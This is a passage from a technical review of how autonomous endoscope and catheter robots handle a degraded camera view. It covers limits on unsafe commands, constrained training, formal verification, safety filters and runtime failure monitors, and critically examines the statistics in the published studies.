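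These checks are weaker against a dirty lens than they first appear, because the fast controller's ranking and the world model's predictions both start from the live image, and the same smear can affect both. None of the seven commands means "stop", so the controller always has to choose a movement or a new target.

Under another rule, if the controller bends the tip eight times in a row without advancing or retreating, the software checks the planned route and then forces a step forward. This gets the robot moving again in a clear airway. But dirt hiding the opening might also cause repeated bending, and the rule would then push the scope forward with no usable view.

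#### The smeared lens

In a clean phantom, the robot reached all 17 planned targets. The researchers then put glycerol, a clear, syrupy liquid, on the lens and repeated five of the routes. The robot completed four and failed on the fifth, in the right upper lobe, where the anatomy is more complex. The average number of actions rose from 270 to 419, which the researchers attribute to hesitation and back-and-forth corrections.

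The timings make that explanation doubtful. The robot is supposed to wait three seconds after each movement, but the runs with glycerol averaged only 386 seconds, enough time for about 128 movements. The count of 419 actions includes switches between target pictures, which don't move the scope. Either about 290 of the actions were switches or the robot didn't always wait three seconds. If they were switches, the glycerol mainly caused errors in the robot's estimate of how far along the route it was.

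The three-second wait is meant to protect the tissue, but it also means the camera takes each picture while the robot is still, which avoids most motion blur. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the same controller would perform if it steered continuously.

#### Pig lungs and a live pig

The researchers next ran 59 routes in three excised pig lungs, which contained real mucus, blood and bubbles. The success rate stayed above 80% for targets as deep as the eighth level of branching. In one example, mucus partly covered the target opening and the robot still bent the correct way. In another, mucus hid the lower right of the image and the robot bent upwards to see past it. The robot failed mainly when mucus stuck to the lens or when bubbles completely covered the opening.

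In one live pig, the robot reached all seven targets. Its final position was on average 4.9 mm from a senior bronchoscopist's, compared with 3.9 mm for a junior bronchoscopist. The robot took 417 seconds per route, and the senior bronchoscopist took 177.

Tests on five routes can show that the robot can finish a route with a smeared lens, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would. A robot that finishes half of such routes in the long run would still finish at least four out of five about 19% of the time. Glycerol is also transparent, so the test doesn't show how the robot would handle opaque dirt such as stool.

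In the live pig, the system reached all seven targets despite breathing. A robot with a true success rate of 65% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same, and all seven targets were in one animal's airways. The live trial also didn't include a smeared lens, so the study never tested breathing and heavy fouling together. The failures in the excised lungs are probably the most informative result, because they show which faults a camera-only system can't overcome.

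### Training a policy to back away

*BiliVLA* handles wall contact differently, by training the policy to retreat. The policy steers an endoscope into the bile duct, the narrow tube that carries bile from the liver to the gut. Its developers collected 10,000 images in a phantom and labelled each with a command. The command usually depended on the target's position, as in EndoVLA's training data. But if the lens was against the wall and the view was blocked, the command was "backward", and the box that normally marks the target covered the whole image.

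The policy attempted each of three tasks 11 times in a phantom. It reached the entrance to the duct in 8 runs, followed the duct to an artificial stone in all 11, and centred the stone in 9. Overall, it succeeded in 28 of 33 runs (85%), while a policy trained by plain imitation succeeded in 14.

The paper also reports a success rate of 58.86% for EndoVLA, which is impossible with 33 runs, since 19 successes would be 57.6% and 20 would be 60.6%. The EndoVLA figure must come from a different number of runs or a different calculation.

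The results don't show how much the retreat labels helped, because the developers never trained a version without them. They did remove two other parts of the training, one at a time, and success fell to 73% and 64%. They include pictures of the robot backing away from the wall, but don't report how often it did so when it should have.

Backing away is usually safer than pushing forward, and endoscopists often withdraw to get their view back. But mucus on the lens can look much like contact with the wall, and withdrawing won't remove it. The policy chooses each command from a single image, so it has no record of how far the endoscope has retreated. If the lens is dirty, the policy could keep withdrawing the endoscope until it leaves the duct. Re-entering is risky because repeated attempts to enter the bile duct make inflammation of the pancreas more likely.

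Withdrawal can also injure the patient directly. If the tip is still sharply bent, pulling the shaft back drags the tip along the wall or hooks it behind a fold. A protruding biopsy tool or a clamp still gripping tissue would make the damage worse. Under a safer version of the rule, the robot would first relax the tip and check that no tool is out, then retreat a short, fixed distance with a limit on force. If the view were still blocked, the robot would stop.

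### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy suits some faults and fails on others.

| Remedy | Helps most with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on degraded images | Mild blur, glare, a thin film of fluid | Can't recover what the camera didn't record |
| Using several frames | Brief blur or a passing bubble | Fails if dirt stays on the lens |
| Force, shape or magnetic sensing | Wall contact, a tip that isn't moving | Doesn't show where the lumen goes |
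| Washing the lens | Mucus, blood or stool on the lens | No help if the lens is against the wall |
| Stopping | Any image that the robot can recognise as useless | Doesn't restore the view |

Training on degraded images is the easiest remedy, because developers can add blur and glare to pictures they already have. *DepthPolyp* (2026) trained five polyp-outlining networks on clean images and found that their accuracy fell by 15.5 to 22.4% on degraded ones. Training on degraded images recovered much of the loss. However, the benefit may not extend to steering, or to faults that were missing from the training. A policy trained this way may also guess at a command when it should stop. Labelling the worst images with a safe command, as BiliVLA's developers did, reduces this risk.

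*DGGAN* (2025) describes methods that sharpen a blurred frame by copying detail from its neighbours, which works when at least one of them is clear. It also describes methods that detect glare and fill in the tissue behind it. *EndoCaver* (2026) sharpens a single image and outlines the polyp in it at the same time. These methods are useful for a doctor looking at a screen but riskier for a robot, because it may treat filled-in tissue as a measurement when it is a guess.

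*EndoStreamDepth* (2025) uses the video stream to keep depth estimates consistent between frames. Its main test was on C3VD, the predecessor of Golhar and colleagues' dataset. C3VD contains only clean colons and slow, smooth camera movement, and *RealSynCol* (2026) found that its consecutive frames are almost static. Good results on C3VD therefore don't show that the method would help during a fast turn through debris. Consistency can also hide an error, since mucus stuck to the lens could produce the same wrong depth in every frame.

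Extra sensors provide information that doesn't pass through the lens. In *Multimodal Progress-Residual Fusion for Anticipating Navigation Retreat in Robotic Flexible Endoscopy*, Ng, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded one operator steering a robotic endoscope through a colon phantom 150 times. Some passages were too narrow to enter. They trained networks to predict from the last 0.8 seconds of data whether the operator would retreat within the next half second. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing would get about 0.04.

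| Information given to the network | Score |
|---|---|
| Video only | 0.38 |
| Motor commands and magnetic tracking of the tip | 0.44 |
| Motor commands and video | 0.51 |
| All three | 0.56 |
| All three, plus the gap between expected and actual movement | 0.58 |

The network without video did slightly better than the one with only video. This makes sense, because a motor that keeps pushing while the tip stays put is a strong sign of trouble, and the image may not show it. The gain in the last row is too small to be sure of. The best network warned of 54% of retreats within the second before they happened, with about one false alarm a minute. The test data contained only 21 retreats, and the study didn't include degraded images, where the extra sensors should help most.

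The Shanghai team deliberately left out such sensors. They argue that tracking hardware adds cost and complexity, that metal instruments disturb magnetic tracking, and that a precise position is of limited use if the lung no longer matches the CT scan. These are good arguments against relying on sensors to locate the tip on a map, but much weaker ones against using them to detect that the tip has stopped moving or is pressing on something, which requires no map.

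*How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) recommends combining the two. The robot would keep a running estimate of its surroundings and weight each source by how reliable it is at that moment. The article is a proposal and doesn't report a working system.

Force sensing would address the most serious gap, since no image shows how hard the tip is pressing, but a sensor is difficult to fit into the tip. *MVP-Tac* (2026) combines a camera and a touch sensor in one small device, which scanned a colon phantom and then pressed on artificial tumours to confirm them. But a rigid robot arm held the device in a channel 60 mm wide, so it has not yet been shown to work on the end of a flexible endoscope.

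Washing the lens is the only remedy that removes the dirt. Hospital colonoscopes already have a lens washer, a water jet and suction, and endoscopists use them routinely, but the policies in ColoACT, BiliVLA and the Shanghai study have no command for washing the lens. Adding one would also help identify why the image is degraded. If the view clears after a wash, the lens was dirty, but if it stays red, the lens is probably against the wall and a short retreat makes sense. The robot would have to wait for the water to drain before moving, because drops on the lens also distort the image.

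The robot should stop first, since it can wash its lens and check its sensors while standing still, without pushing on anything. But it can't stay stopped for long, because a stalled scope can also harm the patient. If a wash and a short retreat don't restore the view, a clinician has to take over.

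## How unsafe commands are limited, trained out or ruled out

The policy can issue a dangerous command even when the image looks fine, and stopping, washing the lens and retreating don't protect the patient in that case. The simplest protection is to limit what the motors can do. Developers can also train the policy to avoid the wall, prove that it never breaks a particular rule, or pass its commands through a filter that changes the unsafe ones.

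### Fixed limits on the motors

A fixed limit applies whatever the policy commands, provided the motor controller enforces it separately. Each kind prevents a different problem:

- A force limit stops the motors from pushing or pulling too hard, for example when the tip has caught on a fold.
- A torque limit does the same for bending, so the tip can't lever against the wall with the motor's full strength.
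- A speed limit shortens the distance the scope travels before the next image can correct a mistake.
- A limit on the change of speed prevents jolts when the policy's commands jump.

These limits have drawbacks. ACRS advances at 6.5 mm per second, whereas Kume and colleagues labelled their expert's movements as "forward" only at speeds of at least 15 mm per second. The robot's unassisted runs averaged 2.9 minutes and the expert's averaged 1.4, and the robot's low speed probably explains part of the difference. A limit on how quickly speed can change is dangerous if it also applies to stopping, so stop commands should bypass it. With a hypothetical limit of 10 mm/s², a scope moving at ACRS's speed would take 0.65 seconds to stop and would travel another 2.1 mm.

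No force limit is safe for every patient. ACRS can push with up to 20 newtons, while *Exerting Forces and Wall Load during Duodenoscopy for ERCP* cites a perforation of pig colon at 14.1 newtons. Inflamed tissue may perforate at a lower force, and a slow push can build up as much force as a fast one. Some force limits don't apply to contact with tissue. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), the 10-newton cap limits how strongly the camera follows an instrument, using a "tracking force" that the software appears to calculate from the instrument's position in the image.

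A magnetic endoscope makes the force at the tip easier to measure. Huang, Yen and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous navigation of a magnetic colonoscope*, put force sensors between a robot arm and the magnet it carries. This magnet and the one in the tip pull on each other equally, so the sensors also measure the pull on the tip. The pull was about 0.6 newtons when the magnets were 10 cm apart vertically and 6 newtons at 2.5 cm, so the robot can reduce it by raising the outer magnet. If the pull keeps falling while the outer magnet moves on, something is holding the tip back. The robot completed 25 of 30 runs through a colon model, but the sensors don't measure how much force the tissue can withstand.

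### Training under a cost limit

A cap limits the damage from a bad command but doesn't make bad commands rarer. Training can make them rarer if the reward reflects how safe a command is, but a reward based on the image may not. Gao and colleagues show two camera positions that would receive the same reward under earlier designs, although one is much closer to the wall. Developers can add a penalty for touching the wall, but training may still produce a policy that pushes against it when the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty.

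Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety separate from the reward. The policy π also receives a cost for unsafe events, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J_r whose expected cost J_C stays within a limit d:

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A common way to solve this combines both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0

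Training changes the policy to increase L and also adjusts the multiplier λ. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit d, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour, and falls once the cost is below d, which gives the reward more weight. For example, if λ is 0.01 and d is 500, a policy with an expected cost of 700 receives a penalty of 2 points.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), Corsi, Marzari and colleagues used this method to steer a capsule through virtual colons. They set a limit of 500 time steps in which the capsule touched the wall. The constrained policies averaged fewer than this after about 300 training episodes, while the average for the unconstrained policies stayed above the limit.

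A limit on the expected cost applies to the average over runs, so individual runs can exceed it. For example, nine runs with no contact and one with 5,000 steps of contact average 500 steps, which satisfies the constraint. The cost also measures how long contact lasts rather than how forceful it is. A light brush and a hard push receive the same cost if they last equally long, and a perforation that takes one time step adds one point.

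A limit of zero would require zero cost, which Corsi and colleagues call impractical to achieve. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) explain that λ can grow very large as the limit approaches zero, which makes training unstable. They tested an alternative, the epigraph method, on a simulated instrument that a human and a robot steer together around an obstacle.

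The epigraph method trains the policy on whichever is worse, its safety or its performance. It measures safety by roughly the worst moment of a run instead of the total, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one collision. The resulting policies had no collisions when the researchers changed the obstacle's shape, although the best policies trained with ordinary penalties generally followed the path more closely. The method averages over runs, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular run is safe.

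Both approaches also depend on the simulator, and *ColoACT* notes that contact between a robot and soft tissue is hard to model. If the simulated wall yields too easily, the policy will learn that pushing is less harmful than it really is.

### Human takeovers during training

A person can also steer the policy away from danger while it is learning. *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HI-PPO, which adds human interventions to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). During early training in a virtual colon, a person watches the same images the policy receives and takes over with a keyboard when the scope gets stuck or is about to do something risky.

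The takeovers affect training in three ways. The person's movements replace the policy's, so the training data include examples of how to recover. The policy loses 2.5 points when the person steps in, while an ordinary step earns at most 1. An extra term in the training objective pushes the policy toward the person's actions.

HI-PPO also has a fixed rule that stops the scope from advancing when the lumen is no longer visible. If the lumen hasn't come back into view after five seconds, the scope backs up along its recent path at no more than 0.5 mm per second.

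Tan and colleagues tested HI-PPO in a virtual colon that they had not used for training. They compared it with human experts, two standard algorithms (soft actor-critic, or SAC, and PPO), and a constrained version of PPO based on Corsi and colleagues' work.

| Method | Average distance from the centreline | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.7 mm | 0.695 |
| PPO | 14.1 mm | 0.732 |
| Constrained PPO | 10.7 mm | 0.783 |
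| HI-PPO | 8.0 mm | 0.862 |
| Human experts | 8.0 mm | 0.885 |

All three uses of the takeovers seem to help. In the sigmoid colon, the hardest segment, plain PPO strayed from the centreline by 33.4 mm on average. Adding any one of the three uses reduced the average to between 27.9 and 29.7 mm, and adding all three reduced it to 16.2 mm.

The safety score is harder to interpret. Its formula is:

S = 1 − (0.4 × n/N + 0.5 × C/N + 0.1 × F/F_limit)

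Here N is the number of recorded positions, n is the number within 5 mm of the wall, C is the number of collisions, and F is the average collision force. A run that stays clear of the wall scores 1.

Suppose a run has 1,000 positions, 100 of them too close to the wall. It would score 0.8595 with one collision at the force limit and 0.855 with ten. The number of collisions barely affects the score because the formula divides that number by the length of the run.

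The formula also uses the average force, which can hide a dangerous collision. Nine collisions at 0.5 newtons and one at 14.1, the force that perforated pig colon, average less than 1.9 newtons, which is below the 2.0 to 2.8 newtons typical of HI-PPO's collisions in the rectum. So a difference of 0.02 between HI-PPO and the experts doesn't mean they would injure patients about equally often.

HI-PPO had fewer collisions than PPO in the sigmoid colon (8 compared with 29) but more in the rectum. Tan and colleagues describe HI-PPO's count in the rectum as lower than those of SAC and PPO, but they report 10 collisions for HI-PPO, 10 for SAC and 6 for PPO.

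They also acknowledge that their virtual colon doesn't deform in real time, which makes the simulated forces doubtful. They assessed only the tip, so the score leaves out looping of the shaft, the usual cause of perforation. *Sample-Efficient Learning with Online Expert Correction for Autonomous Catheter Steering* (2026) uses a related method at forks in blood vessels, mainly to make training more efficient.

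### Proving that a policy obeys a rule

Formal verification can prove how a policy behaves on every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only the images used in the test. Corsi and colleagues combined formal verification with constrained training in their 2023 study.

The capsule was 36 mm long and 14 mm wide, and it moved forward at a constant 3 mm per second. The policy could only turn it up, down, left or right, or not turn it. To keep verification manageable, each camera image was divided into a four-by-four grid, and the policy received only the average brightness of each square. Its input was therefore 16 numbers between 0 and 1, labelled here x₀ (top left) to x₁₅ (bottom right).

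The wall looks bright when it is close, because it reflects more of the capsule's light. Corsi and colleagues therefore wrote four rules, one for each edge of the image, which forbid turning towards a bright edge. The rule for the top edge is:

if x₀ to x₃ are all between 0.8 and 1,
and x₄ to x₁₅ are all between 0 and 0.6,
then the policy must not choose "up".

A program called VeriNet then searched for a counterexample, meaning a grid that fits the first two lines but makes the policy choose "up". Infinitely many grids fit those two lines, so the program can't try them one by one. Programs of this kind calculate bounds on the network's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. If the bounds show that "up" can never get the highest score, the rule holds for the whole range. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the program splits the range into smaller pieces and checks each one. It continues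 until it finds a counterexample or has ruled one out everywhere.

#### Three policies out of 300

Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies on the hardest of four virtual colons, each from a different random starting point. They selected the 300 that reached the end most often with the fewest collisions. The results cover 300 policies trained with the cost limit and 300 trained without it.

| Rule | Unconstrained policies that broke it | Constrained policies that broke it |
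|---|---|---|
| Don't turn up towards a bright top edge | 300 | 221 |
| Don't turn down towards a bright bottom edge | 246 | 198 |
| Don't turn left towards a bright left edge | 80 | 53 |
| Don't turn right towards a bright right edge | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that obeyed all four rules** | **0** | **3** |

Both training methods had a 100% success rate in all four colons, so the success rate didn't reveal these violations. Limiting wall contact during training made violations less common but had little effect on violations of the right-edge rule. This isn't surprising, because the training included nothing about bright edges.

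Every unconstrained policy broke the rule for the top edge. Corsi and colleagues suggest that bright top edges were rare during training. In one example, a policy turned safely for one grid but towards the bright edge for another that differed by only 0.18 in a single square. In a plot of one policy's violations along a colon, most were at sharp bends.

The three policies chosen from 300 are proven to obey the rules for every grid in the specified ranges, however many other policies failed. Choosing them by test runs would be a weak basis for trust, since a few of the 300 would probably pass by luck.

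#### Why the rules don't prevent perforation

Each of the four rules forbids a turn, but the capsule keeps moving forward whatever the policy chooses, so a policy can satisfy all four and still drive straight into the wall. If the wall fills the view and all 16 squares are bright, none of the rules applies, because each requires some of the image to be darker. The rules also don't apply if even one square has a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8. They cover only about 14 in every million possible grids. Real images aren't spread evenly over those grids, so the rules may apply more often in practice, but most situations still fall outside them.

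Brightness is also an imperfect sign of distance, because a wall covered in blood can be close and dark, and averaging it over a square can hide a narrow fold. The simulated capsule had no shaft, so the study also left out loops. The proof is valid, but it concerns the network's response to certain patterns of brightness, and the link between those patterns and injury is an assumption.

Corsi and colleagues planned to test their method on a real robot and with fluids, polyps and moving tissue. Most later endoscope policies are harder to verify. Tan and colleagues criticised the coarse grid and the small set of turns as unsafe in themselves, and gave HI-PPO a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which is 49,152 numbers instead of 16. EndoVLA is much larger still, with 7 billion parameters. Verification could still be useful for a small, separate network that makes one safety decision, such as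 whether to permit forward motion.

### Filters that alter commands

A safety filter checks each command from the policy before it reaches the motors. Such filters usually change a command only as much as necessary to keep the robot safe, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes. The policy can be any network, since the filter needs only its output.

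Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter permits a command only if h doesn't fall too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

If h is the distance to the wall, the rule limits the robot's approach speed to γ times that distance, where γ is a gain the engineer chooses.

With a gain of 1 per second, a scope 5 mm from the wall may approach it at up to 5 mm per second. If the policy commands 6.5 mm per second, the filter reduces it to 5. The permitted speed falls as the scope gets closer, so a scope moving at the limit is 1.8 mm from the wall after one second, 0.25 mm after three, and in theory never touches it.

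If the wall is still 5 mm away but the depth network estimates 10 mm, the filter permits 10 mm per second and lets the command of 6.5 mm per second through unchanged. If the network always doubles the distance, its estimate still shrinks to zero at the wall, so the scope slows down in time. If it always adds 5 mm, the filter still permits 5 mm per second when the scope reaches the wall.

Errors of this size are realistic. *Real-time Monocular 2D and 3D Perception of Endoluminal Scenes* (2026) reports an error of about 4 mm for depth from a single endoscope camera and describes this as typical of current methods. Subtracting 4 mm from every estimate as a margin would often leave the scope stuck in a narrow or collapsed segment. With a correct estimate of 5 mm, the scope could approach at only 1 mm per second, and below 4 mm it couldn't approach at all. Some errors would still exceed the margin.

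The gain involves a similar compromise, since a higher gain lets the robot brake later. The calculation also assumes the filter checks the distance continuously. But with a gain of 1 and a new image every 0.91 seconds, the scope could cover 91% of the remaining distance before the next check.

A rule against touching the colon wall is probably wrong for a colonoscope, because its shaft and tip touch the wall throughout a normal examination. A better barrier function would be how far the contact force is below a safe maximum, but a standard colonoscope can't measure that force.

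### Filters on surgical and endovascular robots

Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, designed a safety filter for the robotic removal of early tumours through an endoscope. The tumour has to come out in one piece, so the tool must cut around it, not into it. The filter's barrier function is the tool's distance from the tumour's centre minus a safe radius. The researchers deliberately placed some points of the planned cut inside that radius, and the filter kept the tool outside it in all three simulated scenarios.

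The simulation gave the filter the exact position and size of each tumour, which a real robot would have to estimate from images. The guarantee also requires the tool to follow the filter's speed commands quickly and accurately, because otherwise the tip can move unsafely even when the command is safe. Kim and colleagues point out that such precise control is difficult in an endoscope, where cables drive the joints, slack delays the motion and there is no room for a sensor in each joint.

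Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, tested a filter on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. A neural network learned from demonstrations how the robot responds to commands. The filter uses the network to predict whether a command will take the instrument into a no-go zone, and adds a margin for the largest measured prediction error. A second barrier function keeps the robot near positions in the demonstrations, where the predictions should be most accurate.

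In ten trials on the real robot, the unfiltered policy entered the no-go zone every time and the filtered one never did. The simulation results were less clear-cut. The table shows some of them for cylindrical no-go zones, with 60 runs per policy and task.

| Task and policy | Collisions, without → with filter | Completed without collision, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a needle, reinforcement learning | 98% → 0% | 0% → 87% |
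| Pick up a needle, imitation learning | 100% → 5% | 0% → 12% |
| Retrieve gauze, imitation learning | 75% → 18% | 13% → 20% |

Hu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe. Some filtered policies still collided, so at least one assumption must have failed in those runs. It was most likely the assumption that the prediction error never exceeds the margin, because a later error can be larger than any measured so far. In the second row, the filter prevented nearly all the collisions, but the policy then seldom finished the task. An imitation policy may not have learned how to continue from the places where the filter takes it.

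The no-go zones were simple shapes that the researchers specified in advance. An endoscope in a moving bowel has no such predefined zones. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes filters that learn directly from camera images and so would not need them. In one of its examples, an overly restrictive filter stopped a robot from spilling the contents of a bag by preventing it from lifting the bag. An image-based filter in an endoscope would also share the policy's camera, so mucus on the lens could cause errors in both.

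The closest test to endoscopic navigation involves blood vessels. In *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution* (July 2026), Chen, Yao and colleagues trained a policy to push and rotate a guidewire, a thin wire that a catheter follows. They filter the policy's commands using model predictive control. At each step, the filter predicts the tip's path over the next few moments and looks for commands close to the policy's that keep the tip near the vessel's centreline and within limits on speed and turning. The robot executes the first command, and the filter repeats the calculation.

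In simulation, the filtered policy reached its target in 146 of 150 runs across three arteries, compared with 138 for the same type of policy without the filter. It also needed fewer steps. In a silicone model of the blood vessels, it succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, with no recorded violations of the vessel boundary.

Chen and colleagues varied the filter's weight from 0 to 1 and got the best results at 0.1. Success stayed above 85% up to a weight of 0.5, then fell from 70% to 40% as the weight increased further. With too much weight, the filter kept the wire near the centreline but overrode the policy's choices about where to go.

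The "no boundary violations" result covers only the tip's distance from the centreline in a flat image. It doesn't cover the rest of the wire, which also rubs against the vessel. The filter's motion model assumes that the tip moves in the direction it points, and leaves out friction and the flexing of the vessel wall. The filter also has no measurement of contact force. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the policy's training penalised closeness to the wall, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the filter.

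*A 2D Image Feedback-Based Autonomous Endovascular Navigation Method* (2026) describes a simpler endovascular robot that retreats when measurements from the image cross fixed thresholds. Its developers ran it 65 times on physical hardware and state that its safeguards don't measure contact force and aren't a formal safety layer.

The filter would be harder to use in the colon than in blood vessels because the colon lacks the fairly stable centreline that a scan can provide for a vessel. Sometimes no command will satisfy every condition. For example, moving forward may bring the tip too close to the wall while a loop in the shaft makes pulling back exceed the force limit. The robot then has to stop and call a clinician.

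## How failures are detected and handed to a clinician

A runtime monitor runs separately from the policy and can warn the clinician, slow the robot or stop it. A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for the clinician to act. The monitor also has to catch most failures without raising many false alarms, because staff will ignore or switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them.

### What a monitor can measure

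One way to detect failures is to check whether the camera image resembles those from successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on images from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar images, so the size of the difference measures how unfamiliar an image is.

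Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger, because a policy can often cope with a new view and can also fail in a familiar one. Measurements of unfamiliarity can also be wrong. *PolypSAM-Open* describes a colonoscopy model that rated surgical instruments as more familiar than polyps. The model scored 0.43 at telling them apart, where guessing would score 0.5.

Another way to detect failures is to train several policies and compare their commands. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this and other monitors on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of a surgical robot, partly in simulation. A monitor that tracked changes in the disagreement among three policies detected only 32% of the failures. It missed all 20 in which artificial blood covered the view while the robot was picking up a needle.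 The three policies had learned from the same demonstrations, so they may have made the same mistakes.

A monitor for lack of progress compares the commanded movement with the tip movement that a sensor records. If the motors have fed in 30 mm of shaft and the tip has advanced 5 mm, the other 25 mm has probably gone into a loop.

Rising force is the most direct sign of danger to the tissue, but a standard colonoscope can't measure it at the tip. Force also gives little warning, since it rises only after contact.

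Huang and colleagues' own monitor checks whether the camera view changes as expected. A network learns from successful demonstrations what the camera normally shows after a given series of commands, and the monitor scores how much the real view differs from that. With a camera close to the instrument, it detected 306 of the 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of the 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera showing the whole scene, it detected only 46% of failures. An endoscope's camera is also close to the instrument, but the tests used artificial tissue and didn't include navigation through an organ.

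### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Most of these monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before an alarm sounds. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using only successful runs, so developers don't have to collect examples of failure. Huang and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They ran the trained policy until they had 19 successful runs of the task.
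2. For each run, they recorded the highest score the monitor gave at any moment.
3. They set the threshold at the highest of the 19 peaks.
4. During new runs, the monitor raised an alarm whenever the score exceeded the threshold.

The reasoning is simple. If a new successful run is like the other 19, its peak is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20. The chance that it ranks highest, and so triggers an alarm, is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. In general, with N calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm probability α, the threshold is the kth-lowest peak, where

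k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With N = 19 and α = 0.05, k is 19. Lowering α to 0.01 requires at least 99 successful runs, and lowering it to 0.001 requires at least 999.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developers might have collected. If all 19 peaks in their set happen to be low, the threshold will be too low and the false alarm rate will be above 5%. The chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is 0.9 to the power of 19, or about one in seven.

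The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means that nobody could tell from the scores which run was the new one and which were the calibration runs. Calibrating on nineteen runs through a clean phantom doesn't meet this condition if the monitor is then used on a patient with an inflamed bowel. Römer and colleagues' results show how the guarantee can weaken. They calibrated their monitor to raise false alarms in 1 to 10% of successful runs, but the rate was 13% with one type of conformal threshold. They had deliberately changed the objects or starting positions in some test runs, and had used the same runs for training and calibration.

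Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To show that a monitor detects failures, developers have to cause real ones in phantoms or excised tissue.

### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that sounds low per image can be intolerable in use. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal images. At 10 images a second, it would raise a false alarm every 10 seconds on average, or 60 in a ten-minute procedure. To average one false alarm in ten such procedures, it could wrongly flag only one image in 60,000.

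Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged images in a row. This helps less when errors come in runs, as a monitor's errors, like a policy's, tend to do. If the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million images, or once in 170 procedures. The last column of the table instead assumes that a wrongly flagged image has a 90% chance of being followed by another, with 1% of images still flagged overall. The distances are based on ACRS's speed.

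| Flagged images required in a row | Added delay | Distance travelled | False alarms per procedure, independent errors | False alarms per procedure, errors in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 60 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 1.3 mm | 0.006 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 5.9 mm | Almost none | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.9 s | 12 mm | Almost none | 0.8 |

Requiring three flagged images before the alarm sounds almost eliminates independent errors but hardly affects errors that come in runs. Requiring 20 reduces the latter to less than one per procedure, but the scope may travel almost its own width before the alarm sounds, and the monitor would miss any danger that lasted less than two seconds.

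Römer and colleagues add up the scores over a short window of recent steps instead. Compared with judging each step separately, this greatly reduced false alarms and only slightly delayed detection. They also tested two ways of combining their image score with a measure of how uncertain the policy's commands were. With the type of threshold that gave 13% false alarms, requiring both scores to be high caught 59% of failures. Requiring only one to be high caught 93%, and much earlier, but also raised an alarm in 57% of successful runs.

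How sensitive the monitor should be depends on what its alarm does. If the alarm only slows the scope for a second, a false alarm does little harm, so a sensitive monitor is acceptable. An alarm that withdraws the scope or calls a doctor from another room needs a higher threshold.

### A failure predictor that pulls back a guidewire

In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) connected a failure predictor directly to a robot's motors. The robot steers a guidewire and catheter through the veins of the head, along the route doctors use to place electrodes that record brain signals from inside a vein. In the first task, it steers them from the jugular vein in the neck to the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. In the second, it continues along that vein to its highest part.

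The policy was trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator. It receives the position of the target and the position of the guidewire, which software extracts from X-ray images, but not the images themselves or the shape of the vessel.

The predictor is a separate network trained on the policy's successful and failed simulated runs. It receives the policy's inputs, their changes since the last step, and how far the run has progressed. It then estimates the probability of failure within the next 20 steps, or about 2.7 seconds in the simulator. A warning appears when the estimate reaches 50%. If the estimate stays above 80% for six steps in a row, the robot pulls the guidewire back for ten steps.

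In simulated runs through a set of veins not used in training, the predictor warned of 165 of 166 failures. It gave false alarms in 9 of 334 successful runs. The warnings typically came about three seconds before the failure.

Robertshaw and colleagues then tested the robot in rigid plastic models of the veins, where it succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. In the anatomy used for training, it completed four of five runs of each task. In the new anatomy, it completed two of five runs of the first task and four of five of the second.

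The predicted risk rose before failures on the physical robot, but it also rose in successful runs. For the first task, it averaged more than 50% through much of the later part of successful runs, so the warning would often have been on when nothing was wrong. Robertshaw and colleagues suspect this was caused by differences in movement, timing or tracking between the simulator and the real robot. Timing could explain much of the problem. Successful runs averaged 10 to 13 seconds in simulation but 85 to 188 seconds on the robot, so a predictor that had learned to associate slow progress with failure would give high estimates for most physical runs.

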